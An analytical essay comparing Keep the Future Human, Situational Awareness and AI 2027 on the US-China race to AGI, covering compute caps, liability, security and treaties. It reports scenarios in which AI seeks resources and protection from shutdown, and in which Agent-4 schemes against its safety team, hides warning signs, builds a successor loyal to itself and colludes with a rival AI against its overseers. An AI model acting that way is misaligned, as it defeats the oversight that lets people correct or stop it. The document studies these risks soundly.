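# Keep the Future Human, Situational Awareness and AI 2027: the argument over racing to AGI

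## Aguirre's case that nobody can win a race to AGI

A few large companies, backed to varying degrees by the US and Chinese governments, are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly all human intellectual work at expert level. Several also aim to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human or group of humans across all domains. Three texts from 2024 and 2025 take very different views of this race.

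Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee of the AI company OpenAI, released the book-length *Situational Awareness* on 4 June 2024. He expected AGI as soon as 2027. According to Lawfare's summary, he argued that the first country to reach superintelligence would gain an economic and military advantage that decides who dominates the world. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he wrote that the United States "must win", and with a healthy lead in time over its nearest rival, to leave room for mistakes. The physicist Anthony Aguirre argued in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that nobody can win, and that governments should therefore stop anyone from building AGI or superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes how such a race could unfold and end.

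Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the forecasters made a recommendation of their own, calling for a deal among the major powers and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Rodriguez and Cox, writing for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, describe the plan as roughly a decade of slower and more open development. It still leads to superintelligence, whereas Aguirre's plan does so only if humanity later decides it wants superintelligence and has strong guarantees of safety.

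### The essay and its terms

Aguirre is a professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. He first posted the essay to SSRN, a repository for academic papers, in November 2023 and kept revising it. An intermediate version, *Close the Gates* (Aguirre, 2024), is dated 17 September 2024, and the final version is dated 5 March 2025. The "gates" in the intermediate title separate the frontier systems of the time from systems that outdo nearly everyone at nearly everything.

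"AGI" has no agreed meaning. OpenAI publicly defines it as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, while its contract with Microsoft reportedly used a threshold of $100 billion in profits. Aguirre defines "full" AGI as a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts and learns new ones. Only a large collection of experts could match that.

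Aguirre also reads AGI as Autonomous General Intelligence, a system that combines three properties to a high degree. Autonomy is independence of action, generality is breadth of tasks, and intelligence is competence at them. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. AlphaFold is superb at predicting protein structures, but it is narrow and does nothing unasked. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, is general but neither very autonomous nor expert. Only humans so far have all three properties, and Aguirre argues that combining them in AI brings both the economic prize and the worst dangers. His whole proposal depends on this definition, because it lets him permit a great deal of powerful AI while restricting systems that strongly combine all three.

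### Why the prize would not be power

Governments say they want AGI for growth and science, but Aguirre thinks a stronger motive is mostly unspoken: military and intelligence leaders see a possible revolution in warfare and fear that whoever gets there first will have an irreversible advantage. He cites an official report by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, whose leading recommendation in 2024 was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Aguirre does not name Aschenbrenner in the essay. The closest he comes to a reply is a footnote objecting to merging the main AI companies with national governments, which some people were "starting to advocate".

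Aguirre argues that people racing to build AGI assume it is like other technologies, so that the state that develops it can control it and the society with the most of it is the strongest. He thinks both parts of this assumption are probably false. In his view, AGI, and superintelligence after it, would absorb power rather than grant it.

AI could take power from people by force. Money, computing power and protection from shutdown are useful for almost any goal, so a highly capable system has reason to acquire them, and nobody knows how to guarantee alignment, which means getting an AI system to reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. But people could also hand over power themselves. Aguirre asks the reader to imagine a military commander whose enemy uses AI in command and control. The commander's own AI plans at many times human speed, and its advice is consistently good. A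 commander who stops to check every plan loses to one who doesn't, so before long the commander is just clicking "yes, go ahead".

This second story doesn't require a malicious machine or a dramatic takeover, so it is harder to dismiss. It is also slower, which gives people more chance to notice it. Both stories end in loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down the AI systems they built. Winning the race doesn't protect the winner, because a race between the United States and China determines, Aguirre writes, "which nation superintelligence gets first". If humanity has lost control to AI, neither the US government nor the Chinese Communist Party still controls its country.

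Aguirre's follow-up study of November 2025, *Control Inversion*, left him "more convinced than ever" that superintelligence would escape human control, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Newsletter November 2025* (2025). Jack Clark, who helps run Anthropic, one of the AI companies in the race, also read the study. In his newsletter, *Import AI 435* (2025), he compared reading such papers to watching a film in which people don't believe the scientists until it is too late, or almost too late.

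### Four ways for a race to end

Suppose the worry about control is wrong, and AGI does exactly what its owner tells it. Aguirre thinks the race is still unwinnable. He pictures a company, perhaps working with its government, on the threshold of AI that rapidly improves itself, while rivals at home and abroad look on. From that point, Aguirre claims, only four things can happen:

- Agreement or outside force stops the race.
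- One party develops strong AGI and then stops the others.
- The racers destroy one another's capacity to race.
- Several parties keep going and reach superintelligence at about the same time.

Stopping the race peacefully is hard because companies would need a government to make them stop, and countries would need unprecedented coordination. People answer any call for caution by saying that the other side will rush ahead, so nobody stops alone. Aguirre thinks the race could still be stopped if the participants come to understand that they are in a suicide race. His example is the late Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union made serious arms reductions after realizing that nuclear winter would make even an unanswered attack a disaster for the attacker.

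Winning the race takes more than building AGI first. If one country has obedient AGI in January and its rival has it in July, the first country has only a six-month lead. To win for good, it must stop the rival from finishing, which requires a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology large enough to overpower everyone else. Aguirre rejects the possible ways of doing this in brief footnotes. He argues that using superior weapons would mean war, explicit or implicit, and that cyberattacks would lead to escalation and then war. He calls the idea of an AGI persuasive enough to make the others quit "magical thinking", and he also rejects the idea of one rich enough to buy them out.

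Aguirre argues that a Chinese government watching the United States close in on such a capability, or an American government watching China, would see a race that can end only with its own disempowerment. Either government has nuclear weapons, intelligence services and a strong motive to act. It would presumably rather steal the AI than destroy it, because anyone who copies the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) has the system. Aguirre doubts that a private company could keep the weights from a powerful state. If theft failed, the government could sabotage training runs or attack chip factories. Such attacks would stop only when the parties could no longer race or could no longer strike. Since each side would believe its survival was at stake, Aguirre expects a catastrophic, mutually destructive war in either case.

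Aguirre argues that if no party stops the others, they all reach superintelligence at about the same time, having developed it as quickly and carelessly as possible. Racing for capability crowds out the slow work needed to control the AI, so they lose control of it and, as Aguirre puts it, AI wins the race. If they somehow keep control, several hostile states each hold extraordinary power, which "looks like war again."

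Aguirre argues that other states will see a new AGI as a threat whether or not its makers can control it. An uncontrolled AGI would threaten everyone, and a controlled one would threaten all its makers' adversaries, so solving alignment would remove only the first danger. Aguirre knows of no existing institution that could host an AGI project without inviting attack. He allows that a multilateral one might, along the lines of proposals for a "CERN for AI", but nobody was close to founding it.

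Aguirre's argument about winning is the strongest part of his case. Anyone who wants to reach AGI first needs to explain what happens afterwards, and being ahead is not an explanation. His claim that a race must end in war or in rule by AI is weaker. It requires rivals to see the decisive moment coming, believe it, and have time to strike. A sudden, secret advance might give them no warning, and a gradual one might never offer a clear occasion. Aguirre uses the Cold War to show that racers can stop, but it also counts against his claim, because two hostile powers held civilisation-ending weapons for decades without fighting each other directly. Superintelligence may break deterrence where nuclear weapons did not, but the essay mostly assumes that it would.

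The list of outcomes is also slightly too simple. It treats agreement as an alternative to winning, and winning as a kind of conquest. But a leader could use its lead to extract an agreement, which is close to what Aschenbrenner hoped for. Situational Awareness presents American leadership as the only realistic path to a nonproliferation regime. The list also omits a race that fades because the technology stalls. Aguirre rejects that possibility on other grounds, and the drafts show why. His estimate of the chance that merely scaling up existing techniques would bring machine reasoning to human level rose from 10% in September 2024 to 95% by March 2025, after a new generation of reasoning models.

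### Caps, liability and licences

Aguirre would control AI mainly through compute, the computation used to train or run it, which is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or FLOP per second for speed. People can copy software across borders for free, but the chips behind advanced AI are scarce and expensive, and one firm, the Dutch company ASML, makes the machines needed to etch them. Manufacturers can also build locks into the chips so that a large cluster needs regular permission to keep running.

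Aguirre would first require developers to declare the compute behind any model above 10^25 FLOP in total or 10^18 FLOP per second when running. That speed corresponds to about a thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about a hundred of its newer B200s, worth about $5 million.

Keep the Future Human next proposes hard caps on computation, starting at 10^27 FLOP in total and 10^20 FLOP per second. The total is about fifty times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4, and larger than any training run before March 2025. It covers all the computation that went into an AI's output: training, fine-tuning, synthetic data, the large model whose answers trained a smaller one, and the computation spent on the answer itself. Earlier computation is excluded only where a human has significantly changed the input, so a developer cannot avoid the cap by building a system in stages. A system that ran at the full permitted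 speed, always using its own earlier output as input, would reach the total in about four months.

The speed cap of 10^20 FLOP per second limits some systems much more than others. Aguirre roughly estimates that a model like the original GPT-4 needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second to process text as fast as a person, so the cap would let it run at least ten thousand times faster than that. But OpenAI's reasoning model o3 used so much computation on certain abstract puzzles that he estimates it would need about 10^20 FLOP per second, the full cap, to match human speed.

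Aguirre's plan would start with the US executive asking companies, on national security grounds, to halt training runs above the cap. The executive would then require registration and hardware controls within about a year. Next, the United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would negotiate an agreement and set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with authority to lower or raise the limits. The United States would warn that it may lift its pause if others refuse to follow, so the plan is not unilateral disarmament. This threat fits awkwardly with Aguirre's view that the race is suicidal, since a rival who believed him would have no reason to fear being left behind.

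The caps target superintelligence. AGI might well fall below them, so for AGI Aguirre relies on liability law. Anyone who builds or runs a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence would face strict liability, under which a victim need not prove fault, and joint and several liability, under which every firm in the chain can be held responsible for all of the harm. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Developers could reduce their exposure to ordinary liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow, passive, small or controllable. Legislators could do this quickly, whereas the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force.

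Licensing would follow, in tiers. A "safety case" is a developer's documented argument that the risk stays below a set level.

| Tier | System | To train it | To deploy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | No requirement | No requirement |
| 1 | Strong in one of the three | No requirement | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Safety case and independent audits |
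| 3 | Strong in all three (AGI) | Advance approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees bounded risk; permanent kill switch |
| 4 | Above either compute cap | Prohibited unless an international agreement lifts the cap | Same prohibition |

Although *Keep the Future Human* argues against building AGI, its tier 3 would let a developer have a licence if it could guarantee control. Aguirre thinks nobody can at present, and that firms facing this much liability would decline to try.

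### Tool AI and an "Apollo project"

Aguirre would keep what he calls Tool AI legal. This is AI that remains under human control because it lacks high autonomy, high generality or superhuman intelligence. He thinks it could deliver almost everything people want from AGI. AlphaFold needed about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. A developer could split a compute budget evenly between general training and training the model to excel in one field. Several limited components could also work together in ways people can follow. When such systems act on their own, Aguirre wants guarantees like those in other safety-critical fields, with a quantified chance of failure and a justification for the figure.

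Aguirre admits in a footnote that pushing hard on any one of the three properties tends to raise the others. This weakens his argument, because a very general and very capable system may be easy to make autonomous. Companies were already moving towards autonomous agents when he wrote, because an agent, unlike a tool, can replace a worker outright. In a Future of Life Institute podcast on his later essay series, *A Better Path for AI*, he again argues for purpose-built tools, liability and international cooperation.

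Aguirre's proposal for national-security officials is an "Apollo project" for controllable and secure systems. It would develop security hardware on chips and the infrastructure to manage those chips. It would fund formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program has a given property, such as a working off-switch. It would also use AI to help rewrite existing software in verifiably secure form, and pay for AI-assisted science through the Department of Energy and the federal research agencies.

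Aguirre thinks a Manhattan Project for AGI would barely bring AGI closer, because money and talent were already going into AI at close to the maximum rate. He cites a forecast of a trillion dollars for AI data centres within a few years. The whole Apollo programme cost about $250 billion in 2020 dollars, and the original Manhattan Project cost less than a tenth of that. But he expects rivals to respond to the new project's aim, however little it achieved. It would prompt China, which excels at national infrastructure, to start its own project, make agreements to limit AI much harder to reach, and alarm other adversaries such as Russia.

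### The costs Aguirre concedes

Delaying AGI would also delay cures for disease. Aguirre acknowledges this as a real drawback, but answers that if AGI can ever be made safe, almost everyone will still enjoy the benefits, whereas a failed rush could end everything. The exceptions are the people who die in the meantime. How much weight their deaths should carry depends on how likely one thinks the catastrophe is, so this answer will not persuade a reader who doubts the rest of the argument.

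Aguirre writes that government control over compute would look "a lot like a nationalization of computation", and he expects resistance over privacy and surveillance. Even complete success would leave large-scale job losses probable over a period of years, along with AI built to persuade and manipulate. He gives "a clear...maybe" on whether society can manage Tool AI at all.

The caps would become less effective over time. As chips improve, smaller and cheaper clusters would cross the thresholds, and regulators would have to watch more hardware. Better algorithms would weaken the caps even more. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If frontier models followed the same curve, the requirement would fall about a hundredfold in five years, and a cap of 10^27 FLOP would allow systems that once took 10^29.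 The agency could keep lowering the limit for a while, but governments would eventually have to regulate by capability or risk instead. Aguirre accepts this. He wants the caps to give people time to decide, with far better science and outside a race, whether to build some controllable form of AGI, or even to let machines run the world.

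## The national-security case for getting there first

Aschenbrenner argues that the United States must win, but he shares some of Aguirre's fears. He thinks nobody can yet fully control a superintelligence, and he expects a close race to be extremely dangerous. He therefore wants the United States and its allies to be so far ahead that the race isn't close. In Situational Awareness' *Parting Thoughts*, he calls this position "AGI realism". He contrasts it with the views of people who want an indefinite pause, who he thinks have no answer to authoritarian governments, and of accelerationists, who he thinks deny the risks only by denying AGI itself.

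His argument has five premises, and most of the weight rests on the first.

### A century of weapons in less than a decade

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to mean billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human ones. Those working on weapons could make a century of military progress in less than ten years. He compares this to an army going from horses and trenches to modern tanks in a couple of years, and to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years after that.

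Aschenbrenner illustrates the value of a technological lead with the 1991 Gulf War, in which he puts the American lead over Iraq at 20 to 30 years. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army. Its troops were dug in, and the US-led coalition barely matched them in numbers, although an attacker would normally want three to five times the defender's manpower. The ground war lasted 100 hours. According to Situational Awareness, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. The coalition had better but not godlike technology, such as guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, better sensors, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

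Situational Awareness predicts that a lead in AI would be decisive even against a rival with nuclear weapons. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines and mobile missile launchers. Swarms of mouse-sized drones could cross the border undetected and sabotage the weapons before launch. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. If the leading country could do all this, the threat of nuclear retaliation would no longer deter it.

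The Gulf War is good evidence that a gap in fielded technology can outweigh numbers. It is weaker evidence about a gap in research, because the coalition had spent years building its equipment and training with it. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would speed up manufacturing too, with growth in the tens of percent a year, though he admits that frictions could slow things down. His claim about nuclear weapons is the most speculative. Iraq had none, and his other example, Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, shows that even a very effective defense may not be enough. Israel and its allies stopped about 99% of the missiles, but the remaining three could have destroyed three cities if they had carried nuclear warheads.

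A much shorter lead might be enough if there is an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid progress from AGI to superintelligence once AI systems do AI research themselves. A few months could then separate roughly human-level systems from vastly superhuman ones. Aschenbrenner thinks the first superintelligences might be able to shut down a military without superintelligence by hacking alone.

### How China could catch up

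In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought the best Chinese models were at most comparable to those of second-tier American labs. But he argued that once the Chinese government takes AGI seriously, it can outbuild the United States and steal the technology it hasn't invented itself.

China could already make chips at 7 nanometres, the process used for Nvidia's A100. Aschenbrenner estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910B gave a half to a third of the performance per dollar of an equivalent Nvidia chip, and he thought China could absorb the difference. Making the logic chip accounts for less than 5% of the price of an Nvidia processor, and processors account for 50 to 60% of the cost of a data centre. Tripling the cost of making the logic chip would therefore add only about 6% to the cost of the data centre, or about a quarter if memory and packaging costs tripled as well. He conceded that it was an open question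 how many such chips China could make.

Situational Awareness expected electricity to be the tighter limit. The trillion-dollar training cluster it predicted would need about 100 gigawatts. Over the previous decade, China had built roughly as much new generating capacity as the United States has in total.

Aschenbrenner saw algorithms as the main American advantage. He attributed at least half of AI progress to them, and he thought that within a few years the American lead in algorithms could be worth as much as a cluster ten or even a hundred times bigger. But he believed that a thief could explain the key ideas in a one-hour call, and that the labs' security was too poor to stop one. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to secure a national programme, judged that the Chinese Communist Party had almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab. Stolen model weights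 would be worse still, because China could copy an automated AI researcher, start its own intelligence explosion, and overtake the United States by taking less care.

Much of the second premise therefore depends on poor security at American labs, and better security would weaken it. Aschenbrenner himself thinks China can compete "at least until and unless" the labs greatly tighten their security.

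### Why losing would be permanent

Dictators have always depended on people who might refuse an order. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would remove this dependence. A single leader could command a robotic army and police force programmed to obey, so there would be no soldiers to mutiny and no chance of a successful uprising. AI systems could also check every citizen for dissent, with near-perfect lie detection. These powers might make a dictatorship permanent, which no past one has been.

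This premise explains why Aschenbrenner accepts so much risk. Waiting might be the better gamble if a Chinese victory meant a bad few decades, but if it meant permanent tyranny, losing the race would be as irreversible as losing control to a machine. He says he doesn't know what the Chinese leadership intends, and that he isn't simply claiming that American values are better. He favours democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, and democracies can correct their mistakes.

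But an obedient robot army would be just as useful to an American president. Aschenbrenner writes that anyone would find it difficult to resist the temptation to use such power, and he relies on American institutions to restrain whoever holds it. The premise is therefore an argument against concentrated power in general, and it favours an American victory only to the extent that those institutions can provide that restraint.

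### Why he doesn't trust a treaty

Aschenbrenner calls it "fanciful" to hope that both sides would agree to go slowly, even if that would make them both safer, because breakout would be too easy. Breakout means abandoning an agreement, openly or in secret, and racing ahead before the others can respond.

Aschenbrenner contrasts this with nuclear arms control in the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union made large cuts to their arsenals, but each kept thousands of warheads. If one had cheated and built a few hundred more, the other could still have destroyed it in retaliation, so cheating would have gained very little. A world with no nuclear weapons would be far less stable, since the first country to build a handful could threaten everyone else. He thinks an agreement to hold back from superintelligence would be unstable in the same way. A secret crash programme that gained a few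 months might give one side a decisive advantage. Both sides would know this, so each would be tempted to cheat and would fear that the other already was.

Aguirre takes the same arms reductions as proof that racers can stop. Aschenbrenner's account is more precise, because he explains that the agreements held because the two sides stopped at a level where neither could gain by cheating. But his conclusion also assumes that a lead of months would be decisive and that the other side wouldn't notice the cheating until it was too late. He gives reasons for the first assumption but hardly discusses the second. If inspectors could detect a large training run within weeks, the other side could resume work before the cheater had gained much.

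### A lead to spend

The fifth premise is that only a healthy lead offers safety. Aschenbrenner expects that during an intelligence explosion, developers may need to pause for perhaps six months to make sure they can trust their systems, or move much of their compute to alignment research. A country two years ahead could pause for six months and keep an eighteen-month lead, but one only two months ahead would end up four months behind, so it would almost certainly not pause.

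He therefore fears a close race nearly as much as a lost one. He thinks a narrow American win would probably be a "pyrrhic victory", with new weapons repeatedly upsetting deterrence and each side tempted to strike the other's data centres before it fell permanently behind. Aguirre includes much the same danger in his list of ways a race can end.

Aschenbrenner proposes that once it is clear the United States will win, it should offer China and other adversaries a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs and give them a share of the peaceful benefits. In return, they would accept safety rules and give up building superintelligence of their own. He thinks they would agree because they could no longer win, and the offer is partly meant to prevent a last desperate attack. But it would come when the American lead has become obvious, which is also when a rival has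 the strongest reason to attack.

### The Project

The Project is Aschenbrenner's name for the US government AGI programme he expected by 2027 or 2028. In the *Situational Awareness* chapter of that name, he says his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive". He predicts that the government will take over whether or not anyone thinks it should. He compares the shift to March 2020, when the United States went within weeks from ignoring Covid to shutting down and spending trillions of dollars. For AI, the trigger might be a frightening demonstration, such as a model that helps a novice make a bioweapon, or the discovery of Chinese spies in the labs.

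Aschenbrenner thinks the labs might "voluntarily" merge into a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government, and he doesn't expect outright nationalisation. The labs might relate to the Pentagon much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Congress would fund the chips and power, and he suggests the Senate should confirm the key officials, since Congress as a whole never knew about the original Manhattan Project.

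Aschenbrenner generally opposes heavy government involvement in technology, and he took the same view of AGI until he joined an AI lab. His reasons for thinking startups unfit for the job are practical:

- **Espionage.** Like Aguirre, he doubts that a private company could keep its weights from a powerful state. Protecting them takes intelligence agencies, extreme vetting and physical security for data centres.
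- **Command.** A chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and would hardly need the staff's help, because AI would be doing most of their work. Aschenbrenner notes that the labs' special governance structures collapsed the first time anyone tested them.
- **Safety.** Commercial rivals would struggle to slow down together. He imagines officials deciding whether to delay a training run by three months over ambiguous warning signs, just as intelligence arrives that China has stolen the weights. He thinks this is closer to fighting a war than to regulating an industry.

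He foresees two international agreements. The first would bind a small group of allies and resemble the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. Britain would contribute Google DeepMind. Japan and South Korea would contribute their part of the chip supply chain, and NATO countries their industry. The second agreement would be open to many more countries, including dictatorships, and resemble the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers states civilian nuclear technology if they forgo the bomb. Members would get the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise that the allied coalition wouldn't use it offensively against them. In exchange, they would agree not to build their own and accept limits on dangerous uses.

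Aschenbrenner first predicts the Project, then argues for it. He says that if the government takeover is coming anyway, it should happen early, while there is time to fix security and build a competent organisation. By the end he calls the Project the only sane option. He is much less sure that it would go well, and says whether the government would be competent may matter more than anything else.

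A former strategist in the effective altruism movement, a philanthropic community with close ties to AI safety, told Fortune in 2025 that talk of a race "becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy". Aschenbrenner declined to comment for that article. He now runs an AI investment fund, also called Situational Awareness. The fund managed more than $10 billion in November 2026, including an estimated $5 billion stake in Anthropic, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*.

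### The commission and the coalition

Other arguments for racing reach Aschenbrenner's conclusion from different premises. The idea of a Manhattan Project-like programme gained official standing in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for one. Aguirre cites this call, and Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, quotes the programme's aim as "racing to and acquiring" AGI. According to *America's Superintelligence Project*, people in Silicon Valley had discussed such a programme for years before Aschenbrenner's essay took the idea mainstream. The commission's stated goal is to get AGI, whereas Aschenbrenner wants a lead long enough to allow for caution. A programme could get AGI without securing that lead.

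Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives allies a larger role. In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by scaling quickly, securing its supply chain and keeping chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use military superiority to put pressure on adversaries, and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually be better off accepting the same offer than competing. He hoped the result might be an "eternal 1991", in which democracies permanently have the upper hand.

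In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei calls stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argues that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he sees no way to enforce an agreement on them. He thinks democracies could slow the autocracies for a few years by denying them chips and chip-making tools, then use that time to build AI more carefully. This is Aschenbrenner's healthy lead, but Amodei would get it mainly by holding China back. Aschenbrenner thought China could work around its disadvantage in chips, whereas Amodei calls chips and chip-making tools the single greatest bottleneck and puts China several years behind in making the best chips in quantity.

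Amodei is also less certain that AI could defeat nuclear deterrence. He thinks AI might find submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or blind the satellites that detect launches. He allows that all of this may prove infeasible, and argues only that the stakes are too high to count on that. He adds that a state might take over others through surveillance and propaganda alone, with no clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense. He lists democratic governments and AI companies, his own industry, among those who might abuse the technology.

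In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei sets out a programme for the coalition. Members would trade chips freely among themselves, defend one another, coordinate their safety rules and reject AI-powered repression. Committed democracies would join first, then other countries willing to meet the standards, and ideally the whole world. At home, he now wants mandatory testing of the most powerful models and a government power to block their release. Anthropic has also become more open to slowing down. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes a 2026 report in which the company said this would "likely" be a good thing, if anyone could do it effectively. That condition matters because Amodei's case for the coalition is largely that nobody can meet it.

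### Tegmark's reply

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit Aguirre runs, answered the coalition strategy within weeks in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either finishes. He puts AGI in the second category because researchers are closer to building it than to knowing how to control it. He argues that if the West races, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners. Tegmark points out that Amodei and Aschenbrenner accept that smarter-than-human AI could take over, but, unlike him, they predict that their own side would keep control.

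His alternative, which is close to Aguirre's, is tool AI under national safety standards and no AGI until its developers can quantify the risk. He compares this to the approval of jet engines, whose failure rate must be below 0.0001% per hour.

Tegmark responds to the problem of enforcement by arguing that the United States and China needn't trust each other at first. Each government would adopt its standards out of self-interest, to stop its own companies from building something that could overthrow it. The two could then harmonise their rules and together press other countries to follow. This answers Amodei's objection only if China's leaders also believe that AGI is uncontrollable. A government that thought it could control AGI would see its rival's restraint as an opportunity.

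A commenter on Tegmark's essay argued that the disagreement is instead about whether loss of control is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. That seems right, because people who think control will probably succeed have much more reason to care who builds AGI first than people who think it will probably fail.

### Winning as economic policy

The Trump administration also talks of winning, and called its AI Action Plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. The plan aims, among other things, to sell American AI abroad as a complete package of chips, models and software. Most of the plan would make sense even if superintelligence never arrived, because the prize is a dominant position in a very valuable industry, along with the military strength and the power to set standards that come with it.

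The definition of winning matters most for sales to China. Selling American chips to a Chinese company is a gain for the United States if winning means market share, but it arms the enemy if winning means reaching a decisive weapon first. Amodei attacks the argument that "spreading our tech stack around the world" helps America win, comparing it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings.

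People can use Aschenbrenner's essay to argue for this simpler kind of race. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who overlapped with him at OpenAI, told Fortune he was worried that Washington would hear only that the United States must speed up at all costs to beat China. Aschenbrenner might not believe that himself, Aaronson said, but "his essay will be used by people who do".

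## Whether winning would make anyone safer

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a race between the United States and China month by month, with two alternative endings. Kokotajlo and colleagues call it a forecast, and they don't endorse many of the choices people make in either ending. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. When they published it, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

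### A race with a two-month lead

In AI 2027, the leading American company, OpenBrain, concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. In mid-2026 its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about six months behind because it lacks chips. In February 2027 Chinese agents steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model, copying them in pieces from about 25 servers in under two hours. The President orders cyberattacks in retaliation, but they do little damage because China has already moved much of its compute to a hardened site. By August DeepCent is two months behind.

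In September OpenBrain has Agent-4, a system better at AI research than any human. Its 300,000 copies do a year's worth of research on algorithms every week. OpenBrain trained it mainly to succeed at difficult tasks, and where answers weren't easy to check, the training couldn't distinguish honesty from the appearance of honesty. Agent-4 ends up with goals of its own. The safety team finds signs that it is working against them and asks the company to stop using it. But the evidence is circumstantial, and stopping could give China the lead. After a whistleblower leaks the team's memo, the government and the company set up a joint committee to decide. It votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in one ending and 6–4 against in the other.

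In the race ending of AI 2027, the oversight committee votes to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4. By November the American lead has grown to three months. China's leader, frightened by American power and by his own researchers' evidence of misalignment, offers large concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he carries on. Officials come to rely on the new system for almost every decision. China's AI is also misaligned, and the two systems arrange a peace treaty that serves them rather than their governments. The successor they build together kills nearly everyone in 2030.

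In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts Agent-4 and later shuts it down. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers and trains a weaker system whose reasoning people can read, which loses it the lead. To compensate, the President closes the AGI projects of five other American companies and has them sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, which then has five times as much as DeepCent. By April 2028 OpenBrain has a superintelligence that does what its overseers want. China hurriedly picks an alignment method that doesn't work, and its AI secretly makes a deal with the American one to betray China. People survive and most live very comfortably. The Chinese government falls, other countries join a world government under obvious American control, and a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials controls the AI.

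This ending depends on many things going right. The committee would have tied if one member had voted differently. The researchers have to catch Agent-4 before it can protect itself, then find a working training method within about three months. Meanwhile, China must not attack or pull decisively ahead. Even then, OpenBrain relies on safety arguments written mostly by AI systems to build its superintelligence, because DeepCent is too close for anyone to take longer. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that the ending makes optimistic technical assumptions and that people muddle through partly by luck.

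AI 2027 is useful because it makes each decision concrete, though a story can't be used to estimate how likely these events are. The people in its race ending are not obviously foolish, and a government worried about China might well make most of the same choices.

### What a lead can buy

OpenBrain's committee has the kind of narrow lead Aschenbrenner fears. It is two months ahead, so a six-month pause for safety work would leave it four months behind. A country two years ahead could pause that long and still be ahead.

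Theft can erase a lead before a pause begins. Suppose the rival copies the leader's weights just before the pause, can run them at once, and then advances at the leader's usual pace. Whether the lead was two years or two months, it falls to zero, and after a six-month pause the leader is six months behind. In practice, the rival also needs enough chips to use the stolen model. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent works at only half of OpenBrain's pace with the stolen model, so OpenBrain can rebuild its lead by continuing to work, which it couldn't do during a pause.

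All of this supports Aschenbrenner's demand for much better security and his view that a close race is the worst kind. Anyone who thinks the race will happen whatever they do should want the more careful side to be far ahead.

But the scenario also supports Aguirre, because nobody in it has a lead close to two years. DeepCent is never more than about six months behind OpenBrain, and OpenBrain's other competitors are three to nine months behind. In the race ending, the United States has a three-month lead and a rival begging for a truce, but it uses none of that lead to work on safety, because being ahead has become the argument against stopping. Aschenbrenner needs a government that works for years to beat China and then chooses to slow down just as it is winning. Even a lead long enough to allow that wouldn't ensure that the government slowed down.

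### Faster research and shorter months

By November 2026 there was evidence that AI had begun to speed up its own development. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its researchers spent 11 weeks on the question, with access to internal data and interviews with roughly 15 employees.

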